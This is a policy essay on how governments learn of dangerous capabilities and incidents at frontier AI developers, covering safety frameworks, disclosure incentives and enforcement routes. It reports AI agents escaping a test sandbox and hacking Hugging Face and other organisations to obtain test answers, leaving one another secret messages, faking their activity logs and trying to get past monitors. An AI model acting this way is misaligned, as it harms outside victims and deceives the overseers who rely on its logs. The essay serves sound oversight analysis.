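A developer that tests only before a public release can also learn of a dangerous capability too late, because its staff may have used the model for months by then. METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommended in January 2025 that laboratories, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

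#### Moving the threshold

A developer can run excellent tests and still have nothing to report if its threshold is high enough. Anthropic's policies show how hard it is to judge a change in a threshold's wording. In 2025, its upper threshold for weapons covered a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program, for example by greatly speeding up existing work. Under the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets the threshold only if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, so that a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

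A model that sped up an existing weapons program without replacing such a specialist might have met the old threshold but would not clearly meet the new one. Anthropic said its May 2026 revision of this threshold was meant to track the threat more closely. It may be right, since a precisely described danger is easier to test for. Its lower threshold, for models that help people with basic technical training make known weapons, changed much less.

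Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the company sees or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. In July, Anthropic clarified that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

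Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10, in a filing for its share sale that *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes. It based this determination on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A company that wanted to stay ignorant, or that had made these revisions to delay the declaration, would have waited for the observations.

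How narrowly a company searches for dangers can matter as much as the thresholds it sets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. They look for dangers in categories they have already named, such as biological weapons and hacking, so they can overlook a danger outside those categories without deciding to ignore it.

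#### Not looking inside the company

Developers may be even less eager to investigate themselves. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that pressure to publish details of internal governance could discourage developers from examining their practices closely, because they might have to disclose what they found. The warning draws on work from 2025 by METR, which published *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* that June. According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR acknowledged that disclosure could give developers an incentive to avoid discovering risks. METR suggested several levels of disclosure, including sharing some information only with government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries.

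The 2026 paper on internal deployments likewise proposes that outside reviewers keep their findings confidential, which would make companies less averse to scrutiny. This should help more when a company fears embarrassment than when it fears the government, and the paper accepts that private sharing cannot stop a regulator from finding a company's practices inadequate.

The paper also argues that a developer benefits from finding problems because it can fix them before they cause an incident or an enforcement action. This is true of flaws that are cheap to fix, but the argument is less persuasive if the fix would delay a valuable model and most of the harm would fall on other people.

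### Why developers test anyway

A company can't sell a model without knowing what the model is good at, so it will discover many dangerous capabilities in the ordinary course of business. The paper on internal deployments notes that developers routinely report results on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. A developer that finds its model excellent at repairing software has reason to suspect that the model can attack software too. A developer also needs to know how well its model can hack before it lets the model act freely on the company's own computers.

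Commercial testing is less likely to uncover a biological danger. Drug companies may want to know whether a model can interpret an experiment, but they don't need a trial of whether novices can make a weapon by following its instructions, or tests of a version that does not refuse requests. Developers therefore probably have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant of biological capabilities, which are also the least profitable to announce.

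Where the law requires testing, a developer cannot lawfully avoid learning about dangers by not testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, including by testing them as an attacker would. The Code of Practice also requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a company cannot rely on a scale whose highest level its model has already reached. In the United States, courts can hold a company responsible for dangers it should have known about, so ignorance is a poor defense if a reasonable developer would have run the test.

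But a duty to test lets a developer choose an easy test unless the law also covers test quality. Suppose that in the earlier example all 100 developers must test and report, and that officials cannot distinguish a good test from a bad one. A weak test costs $1 million and catches one dangerous model in four. A developer that uses it has a 5 percent chance of a bad result, so it can expect to gain $(0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 − 1) million, or $13 million. With the reliable test, it would expect to lose at least $6 million.

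All 100 developers choose the weak test. Officials receive five warnings, which is better than none, but they also receive 95 clean results, 15 of them for dangerous models. Without the duty, officials would at least have known that nobody had tested those models.

California's law is open to this problem because a large developer writes the published framework it must follow. A developer that promises only weak tests in its framework can comply with it by running weak tests. A stronger duty would let someone else choose the tests, or at least judge them.

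Some companies have already accepted outside testers. The paper on internal deployments reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026. One METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

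*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. These measures could make it harder for managers to avoid a test that their staff think necessary. But the accord is voluntary, and companies tempted to avoid a finding have less reason than others to invite an auditor.

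### What companies promise to tell governments

A developer that does test may still say very little about the results. Its safety framework shows how much it has committed to disclose. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, collected companies' commitments to notify governments. It found one each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

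| | Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the promise | "will notify" | "aim to share" | "will" share |
| Trigger | The model needs protections above the company's second safety level | The model reaches a critical capability level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety | The model reaches the threshold for new chemical or biological weapons |
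| Content | That the model needs those protections | "relevant information" | The most worrying routes to a weapon, with policy recommendations |
| Recipient | "a relevant U.S. Government entity" | "appropriate government authorities" | "policymakers" |
| Deadline | None | None | None |

Anthropic's 2025 promise was the clearest of the three. Because it said "will," the company had no choice once the condition applied, and the condition concerned the model rather than the quality of the company's safeguards. But the company itself decided when a model required stronger protections. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without having determined that the model definitely needed them, so a lawyer reading the promise literally could have argued that it did not apply.

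Google DeepMind's wording, carried over from version 2.0 of its framework, gives it more ways to avoid giving notice. The company only aims to share information, and only "where it will facilitate safety of frontier AI". Because of the word "unmitigated", it can also stay silent if it trusts its own safeguards, even though officials might have wanted to check them or warn others about the capability.

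The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires adequate safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level, and during development as well for one that reaches "Critical". The company also regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has blocked, but officials would learn about a capability from these reports only after someone had tried to misuse it.

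#### A promise that disappeared

Anthropic's July 2026 policy no longer contains a general promise to notify a government. Anthropic probably removed it in the complete rewrite of February 2026, since the changelog for later versions does not mention the removal. When Anthropic (2026) announced that rewrite, it listed greater transparency and accountability among the aims.

Anthropic may have had innocent reasons for dropping the old notice. By 2026 its leading models routinely needed the stronger protections, so officials would have learned little from a notice that another model needed them too. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which is far more detailed than the old notice had to be. It also made separate promises to the government after the Fable dispute, including early access to some models.

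A gap remains because the reports cover only publicly deployed models and certain internal ones. Anthropic must include an internal model if it could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding such a model. Neither rule mentions biological capabilities in unreleased models.

Under the old policy, the February finding that an unreleased model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon would have led to a notice, but with no deadline. Google DeepMind's wording would allow the company to stay silent if it considered the risk mitigated because the model was locked up. Under its July policy, Anthropic promises to share weapon routes with policymakers only at the threshold for new weapons, so a model that helps make a known weapon would not trigger that promise. OpenAI's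 thresholds would require the company to have safeguards but not to notify officials.

State law gives companies a reason to promise less. A large developer in California can be fined for breaking its own framework, so publishing "we will notify" is riskier than publishing "we aim to share", and saying nothing is safest. Anthropic handles the state's requirements in separate compliance documents, so a promise in its main policy may not carry the same legal weight. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

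#### How outsiders grade the policies

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each company on 65 criteria taken mostly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the low scores are not simply due to an impossible standard.

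The assessors found that commitments about important decisions, including whether to pause development, relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". This wording made it hard for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it had kept its word. The assessors also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Its index covers a company's whole approach to safety, which explains how OpenAI could match Anthropic without promising to notify anyone. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and measure much more than how open companies are with governments. The percentages also reflect what companies have written down, so a company with a poor framework might still call an official when it finds something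 alarming.

### Why a precise warning may not be believable

A developer can give vague notice without trying to evade. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that when a speaker and a listener want different things, and the listener cannot check the speaker's claims, the listener may be able to believe only broad statements.

Suppose a developer knows its model's risk, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. It sends officials a message they cannot check, and they choose a response on the same scale, where 0 means no restriction and 1 the harshest. Officials want the response to equal the risk. The developer wants it to be lower than the risk by an amount b, but no lower than that, because an accident would hurt the company too. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wants, so doubling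 the distance quadruples the loss.

Let b be 0.05. If officials believed exact numbers, a developer with a risk of 0.60 would report 0.55. Officials would learn to add 0.05 to every report, the developer would subtract another 0.05, and the numbers would soon give officials no information about the risk.

Three broad categories can survive this problem:

| Message | Risks for which the developer sends it | Officials' response |
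|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.53 | 0.27 |
| "Elevated" | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.70 |
| "Severe" | 0.87 to 1 | 0.93 |

Officials respond to each message with the middle of its range, which is their best guess. The developer at 0.60 wants a response of 0.55. If it honestly reports "elevated", the response is 0.70, which is 0.15 too high. If it claims "low", the response is 0.27, which is 0.28 too low. The developer would benefit from a small lie, but the categories allow only a large one, so it tells the truth.

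The boundaries have to fall where the developer is indifferent between two messages. Take a boundary at a, with a category of width w below it and one of width v above it. The two responses are a − w/2 and a + v/2. The developer at the boundary wants a − b, and it is indifferent only if that lies halfway between them:

a − b = a + (v − w)/4

so that

v = w − 4b

Each category must therefore be 4b narrower than the one below it. When b is 0.05, the difference is 0.2, and three categories that fill the scale have widths of about 0.53, 0.33 and 0.13. Three is the maximum because four would need widths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and a width can't be negative.

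The categories are narrower at higher levels of risk because every developer would like officials to think its risk is a little lower than it is. A claim of low risk is therefore suspect and can only be imprecise. An admission of severe risk goes against the developer's interest, so officials have good reason to believe it and can interpret it more precisely.

As the two sides' interests diverge, fewer messages remain credible:

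| Gap between the two sides' wishes (b) | Most messages that can be credible |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 |

When b is 0.25, no developer has a reason to admit to a severe risk, so all developers send the same message and officials learn nothing from it. Even a developer with a risk of 1 wants a response of only 0.75. If it admits the truth, the response is 1, which is 0.25 too high. If it sends the same message as everyone else, officials respond to the average risk with 0.5, which is 0.25 too low. It is therefore indifferent between the two, and any developer with a slightly safer model prefers to send the common message.

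These numbers are upper limits, because officials may also ignore messages they could have believed. But even a few crude messages can be valuable. With b at 0.05, the three messages remove about four-fifths of the officials' average squared error. The remaining imprecision also hurts the developer, because officials sometimes restrict it more than its model warrants. The developer would be better off if it could commit in advance to reporting the exact number.

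The model applies only to statements that officials cannot check. When they can check the facts, they can treat vagueness as a bad sign, as Grossman's buyer did with the box of apples. A notice usually contains both kinds of statement. Officials may be able to confirm that a model completed a particular test, but will find it harder to check the company's opinion that its safeguards are adequate. A developer that expects a long and costly restriction probably has a large b, so its reassuring opinions deserve little weight.

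Officials can get more precise notices by asking for transcripts and test results instead of a company's overall judgment. They can also reduce b by responding less severely than the company fears, because a company that gains nothing by slanting its account can give a detailed one without hurting itself.

### Honest reasons for vagueness

A company may also be vague because it doesn't know the answer. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed it, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. To avoid relying only on those assessments, it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

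The November declaration shows that honest uncertainty can look confusing. According to Zinner, an earlier version of Anthropic's prospectus said the company "may imminently meet" the automated-research threshold. On November 9, its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2 said the model had not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, the company told investors that it had met the threshold.

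As Zinner points out, these statements can all be true, since one concerns a single model and another the company's overall progress. But an official who read only the technical report would get a less alarming picture than one who read only the filing. A notice to the government could have stated both judgments together and explained the evidence for each.

Details can also be dangerous, because they might help someone build a weapon the model can assist with or get past the company's defenses. The paper on internal deployments says that a company can usually describe the training that shapes a model's behavior safely, but that details of specific safeguards, such as monitoring systems, could expose their weaknesses. It recommends that companies give the public a summary and send the sensitive parts to regulators or trusted reviewers through secure channels, much like the differential disclosure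 that Kolt and colleagues proposed.

Danger is therefore a good reason to keep details out of a public document but a weaker reason to withhold them from an official with a security clearance. Anthropic's July policy usefully requires the company to note each redaction in a public Risk Report and try to explain it, so officials at least know what to ask for. California's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas in general terms is more serious because the state had already asked.

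Being unsure how dangerous a model is does not excuse a developer from giving details. A developer could tell officials that six of ten novices completed a difficult laboratory step with the model's help, compared with two of ten without it. It could add that it doesn't know whether any of them could have finished the whole process, and say which further test would settle that question and when it expects the result. Officials would then have enough information to decide whether to prepare.

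## How could a government tell that a notice was withheld?

A government that receives no notice cannot tell from that alone whether the developer tested its models and found nothing dangerous, did not look for dangerous capabilities, or found some and withheld the notice.

To prove a violation, officials would have to show that the company had a duty to report, that it knew the facts that triggered the duty, and when it learned them. Proof that the model is dangerous would not be enough. The state deadlines all depend on when the company learned those facts. The evidence for that date is in test results, chat messages and meeting notes, most of which only the company holds.

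### How much to read into a quiet year

Suppose 100 developers each train one new model in a year, and officials believe that 20 of the models have a dangerous capability. Forty developers test well and would report such a capability, 30 test well and would hide it, and 30 don't test. Dangerous models are equally common in all three groups, and officials don't know which group each developer is in.

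Eight of the candid developers find a dangerous capability and report it, and the other 92 developers send no notice. The table breaks down those 92, then repeats the calculation for a year in which models have become so capable that 80 of the 100 are dangerous.

| Why the developer is silent | 20 dangerous models | 80 dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Candid, and found nothing | 32 | 8 |
| Would have hidden a finding, but found nothing | 24 | 6 |
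| Is hiding a finding | 6 | 24 |
| Didn't test, and the model is safe | 24 | 6 |
| Didn't test, and the model is dangerous | 6 | 24 |
| All silent developers | 92 | 68 |

Before the year began, each developer had a 6 percent chance of hiding a finding. After a silent year the chance is 6 in 92, or 6.5 percent, so officials should barely change their estimate. They can worry a little less about the model itself, because the chance that it is dangerous has fallen from 20 percent to 13 percent. In the year with 80 dangerous models, silence raises the chance of a hidden finding from 24 percent to 35 percent.

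Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, explains the difference. A developer that is hiding a finding is always silent, so the rule reduces to

P(hiding | silence) = P(hiding) / P(silence)

The left side is the chance that a silent developer is hiding something. If nearly every developer would be silent anyway, P(silence) is close to 1, and dividing by it makes little difference. A year without a notice is suspicious only if officials had good reason to expect one, and to judge that they need their own estimate of what the newest models can do.

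Evidence from a developer's silence builds slowly over the years. If there are 20 dangerous models a year, five years of silence raise the probability from 30 to 41 percent that a developer is one that would hide a finding. Even if officials examine a silent developer's model and find a dangerous capability, the developer is as likely to have never looked for it as to have hidden the result.

In July 2026, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had escaped containment, and that the silence of Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't mean they had nothing to disclose. By the end of September, Meta had disclosed that one of its models hacked another company during a test. Google had also confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street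 Journal asked, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). It is unclear when Google learned of the hacks, so it may have been silent in July because it didn't yet know about them.

Companies can easily miss their own incidents and lapses. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems in three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search overlooked some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for METR and found a fourth incident, from January. The company had kept the record of that incident for about seven months without knowing what was in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. A security blogger who read *Anthropic's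 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) pointed out another lapse, a gap in Anthropic's classifiers that lasted eleven months before the company noticed.

### Who learned of the Hugging Face attack, and when

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test got onto the internet and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to get the answers. Knowledge of it spread roughly in this order:

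1. OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, weeks before the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.
2. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.
3. Hugging Face reported the attack to the local police before it knew whose models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.
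4. On July 16, Hugging Face told the public that it had suffered an unusually automated attack.
5. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried it out.
6. On August 10, a California official told a legislative hearing that the company had not been obliged to report it.

OpenAI also told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. KQED, which relayed this, gives no dates, so some officials may have heard from the company before the public did. But the earliest known report to any authority came from the victim and described a crime by an unknown attacker, so the police could not have learned from it that an AI company had lost control of an unreleased model.

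Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said at the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office receives incident reports under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. An office that only receives reports cannot tell whether developers are complying, because it has no other record of incidents to check the reports against.

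#### Why the state laws probably did not apply

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or other serious harm, and the attack caused none. Only the fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, could still apply, and it has three conditions.

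A notice is required only if the model used deceptive techniques to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. OpenAI's models had got past their restrictions to steal test answers, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to conceal it. They might simply have used every means available to complete the task.

The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to produce it. KQED treats this exclusion as covering OpenAI's kind of test. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the wording, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment and apparently did not intend to find out whether its models would attack a real company.

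Finally, the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest condition to meet, because the attack injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. They concluded that the laws arguably did not require a report.

The evidence of deception grew stronger in late August, when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their investigation. They found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, Mission Local reports. The condition about catastrophic risk was still open to argument. Snow had testified more than two weeks earlier, so the state had given its view of the threshold before some of the most relevant facts came out.

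Arnold and Llerena see a general flaw in these reporting rules. A developer has to report an incident only if it was deceptive and showed a greater risk, but often nobody can tell whether it did without an investigation, which the report is supposed to start. Even when a company must report, the laws require little more than the date and a short summary. Such a report would leave out how long the company took to notice the attack and whether it had seen similar ones before.

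An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The employee said that OpenAI closely monitors agents on Codex, its coding platform, but does not by default monitor the separate system on which it evaluates models. If so, OpenAI was least likely to notice misbehavior in the models whose dangers it was measuring.

### An incident is not a capability

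The attack was an incident, with particular dates and a victim, but a model can have a dangerous capability for months before any incident occurs. An incident can be evidence of a capability, and anyone who read OpenAI's announcement learned that its models could find and exploit an unknown software flaw. But OpenAI could have discovered the same skill in a test that went to plan, and there would have been no victim to report it to the police.

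In *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping a test environment or trying to get past monitors. Many of the incidents were not yet public.

The number is weaker evidence of concealment than it seems. It includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, and most of the incidents caused no known harm outside the companies. Developers also run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, and a model that misbehaved in 1 percent of 2 million runs would produce 20,000 incidents. An agency that received a separate report on each would struggle to find the few that resembled the Hugging Face attack. It would be better off asking for counts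 by type and full details of the worst incidents.

The later report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), was published on November 24 and was about capabilities. More than two dozen sources described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests.

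Either company may have told officials about these models in confidence, so the article does not show that anyone withheld a notice. If the companies keep their strongest models internal for good, as some insiders want, nobody outside could test them, so officials could not rely on outside tests to discover that a notice was withheld.

The public sometimes sees signs of what an unreleased model can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An official who hears of this should raise their estimate of how many dangerous findings exist, which moves them towards the right-hand column of the table above. But a proof is weak evidence of whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

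The people and procedures that might expose a withheld finding differ in what they can prove:

| Who or what exposes it | An incident that affected outsiders | A capability in an unreleased model | What the company knew, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Government testers | If it happens in their own tests | If they receive the model | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes | If their contract allows it |
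| Victims and rivals | Yes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Subpoenas and audits | Yes | If someone asks for the right records | Yes |
| Later releases | Rarely | Yes, but late | Only by inference |

### Employees

An employee who saw the test result can prove everything officials need to establish, including the date. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

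Most people at a developer are outside that group. The San Francisco Public Press reports that amendments in the final weeks before passage narrowed who qualifies and which problems they may report. The final text excludes thousands of low- and mid-level staff, along with freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members.

In the example of the February 1 biological finding, a member of the biology testing team would probably qualify for protection, and the finding closely matches the definition of catastrophic risk. So the employee might be free to report a finding that the company has no duty to report. But the company could argue that a model confined to its own network poses no "specific and substantial" danger, and the employee would be risking their career on how a court interpreted those words.

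An engineer who came across the same result while maintaining the servers would have less protection. California's general whistleblower law covers ordinary employees who report a breach of the law. But a company that withholds this finding has not breached SB 53, so the general law would not obviously protect the engineer.

Employees have often gone to the press. The two dozen sources in November spoke to a reporter, as did the OpenAI employee in July. SB 53 does not protect conversations with journalists. Other employees may have gone to officials in confidence, which the public would not know. A company can also reduce the number of potential informants by showing a result to very few people, and it has better security reasons for doing so when the finding is more dangerous.

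### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute found one serious problem before the developer had reported it. The institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5, with the usual safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately allowed. In nine of 43 runs, the model exceeded the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute published its report on August 4, and Anthropic's analysis followed in October.

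This worked because Anthropic had supplied the model and the behavior was common. If a model does something dangerous in one run in a hundred, a tester who does 43 runs has about a 65 percent chance of never seeing it. A government without access to a company's best internal model can test the public models repeatedly without learning about the internal one.

A test by officials also cannot establish what the company knew, but it can produce a useful lead. If officials get a far more alarming result than the company reported for the same model, they can ask to see the company's own tests and their dates.

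### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators who read a company's internal documents can compare what the company knows with what it publishes. METR did this for Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which has a public and an internal version.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

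The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could identify what Anthropic had kept from the public but not what it had left out of both versions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had the same problem, with less access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he gives the company some of the credit only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

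#### A threshold that Anthropic may already have crossed

METR had much more access for two documents it published on November 5. They concern a capability, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of the company's thresholds then depended on whether the pace of AI progress had doubled.

In its public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the internal version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two and said that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the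 company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met on November 10.

Anthropic's public statement in August matched its best estimate, so it was not a lie. But it left out a doubt that the company had put in writing, on a point where a small error would change the answer. An official who read only the public statement would have thought Anthropic was more certain than it was that it had not crossed this threshold. None of the state laws required Anthropic to report that it might have crossed it, and it would be hard to show that the company had "discovered" anything.

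METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. That right is valuable to a government even when the redactions are justified, because officials can ask for specific evidence that they know exists.

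OpenAI set tighter limits on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It restricted METR and Redwood Research to events in the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed its security failures, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew. They could establish in detail what the agents did, but a regulator trying to prove that a report was late would have learned little about when the reporting period began.

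An embedded evaluator can therefore give good evidence only on matters the contract covers. The company also chooses the evaluator and can decline to invite them back, which gives evaluators a reason to be cautious. A government that can set the terms of access by law does not have to rely on these contracts.

### Victims, rivals and contractors

Hugging Face noticed the attack because it had engineers watching its systems, but not every victim notices. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website for health statistics on June 18. ABC News reports that he did so after a phone call with Sam Altman, and that he complained the company had taken too long to reveal the breach. No personal information was involved. Even though the victim was a government, the public didn't hear about the breach for about three months.

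Outside researchers can sometimes detect an attack that the victim missed. The research lab Transluce found that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a website of the US Education Department's civil rights office. In California, a victim or researcher can also report a critical safety incident without waiting for the developer. The law firm O'Melveny notes that SB 53 tells the state's emergency office to accept such reports from members of the public as well as from developers.

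Contractors are a less obvious source of evidence. The security firm Irregular ran the tests in which Google's and Meta's models hacked other companies. Irregular said Meta's episode involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. When several developers use the same contractor and one discloses a problem, officials can ask the others about it.

Rivals have more expertise than most victims, and Amazon's warning about Fable 5 shows how fast officials will act on a rival's warning. But a rival can examine only the models it can use. If an unreleased model had a dangerous biological capability, rivals could offer no useful evidence, and there would be no victim until it was too late to prevent the harm.

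### Subpoenas and audits

A subpoena can obtain records that prove what a developer knew, such as a message in which a tester tells a manager about a bad result. But officials must already suspect something before they use one. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of publicly known incidents, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. A request for documents about those incidents might not turn up an unrelated biological finding.

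A company's answer may also contain little information, as the state alleges in its suit against OpenAI. Less formal requests are less effective. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records with little success. Arnold and Llerena argue that authorities receiving incident reports need investigative powers, since they often won't know which details matter until after a serious event. They add that as long as reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't.

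An auditor can check a developer's conduct without first suspecting that it withheld a notice. The July 2025 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The requirement had been removed by September, and the committee's later analysis lists the removal among the changes made to address opposition. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have required annual audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

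How much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor asks for. Suppose a company has 1,000 test records, one of which contains the dangerous finding. An auditor who reads 50 at random has a 5 percent chance of seeing it. An auditor who asks for every result above a set score will see it unless the company destroyed or altered the record, which is much riskier for its staff than keeping quiet. An audit limited to whether the company followed its own framework might miss the finding if the framework contains no promise to report it.

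### Later releases

When a company releases a model, outsiders can compare the documents it publishes with those it promised. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so with its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could identify this omission only because OpenAI had said in advance what it would publish, so outsiders can't use this method to discover a test that a company never mentioned.

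In February, a watchdog compared OpenAI's framework with its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex and concluded that the model needed extra safeguards. OpenAI interpreted the framework differently, saying the safeguards were necessary only if high hacking ability came with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Fortune reported that OpenAI had judged from indirect tests and its experts' opinions that the model lacked such autonomy. An outsider who read both documents could still not tell whether the company had left anything out.

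A release also lets outsiders test the model. If they find a dangerous skill within a day, using ordinary methods, the company will struggle to argue that its own months of testing missed it. But by then the warning is late, and outsiders can't test a company's best model if it is kept in-house.

### Adding up the chances

Several weak channels can together make concealment much riskier. Take an unreleased model with a biological capability, and suppose there is a 6 percent chance that an employee reports it, a 3 percent chance that an outside evaluator does, and a 1 percent chance that it leaks by accident. The chance that at least one of these happens is

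1 − 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99 = 9.7 percent

which is close to the 10 percent assumed earlier for a model that nobody outside the company has used. If better protection raised the employee's figure to 12 percent, and fuller access raised the evaluator's to 15 percent, the total would be 26 percent. In the earlier example, telling the government became cheaper than silence at 25 percent.

The sum assumes that the channels are independent. They may not be, because a company that restricts a result to five people hides it from potential informants and evaluators at the same time.

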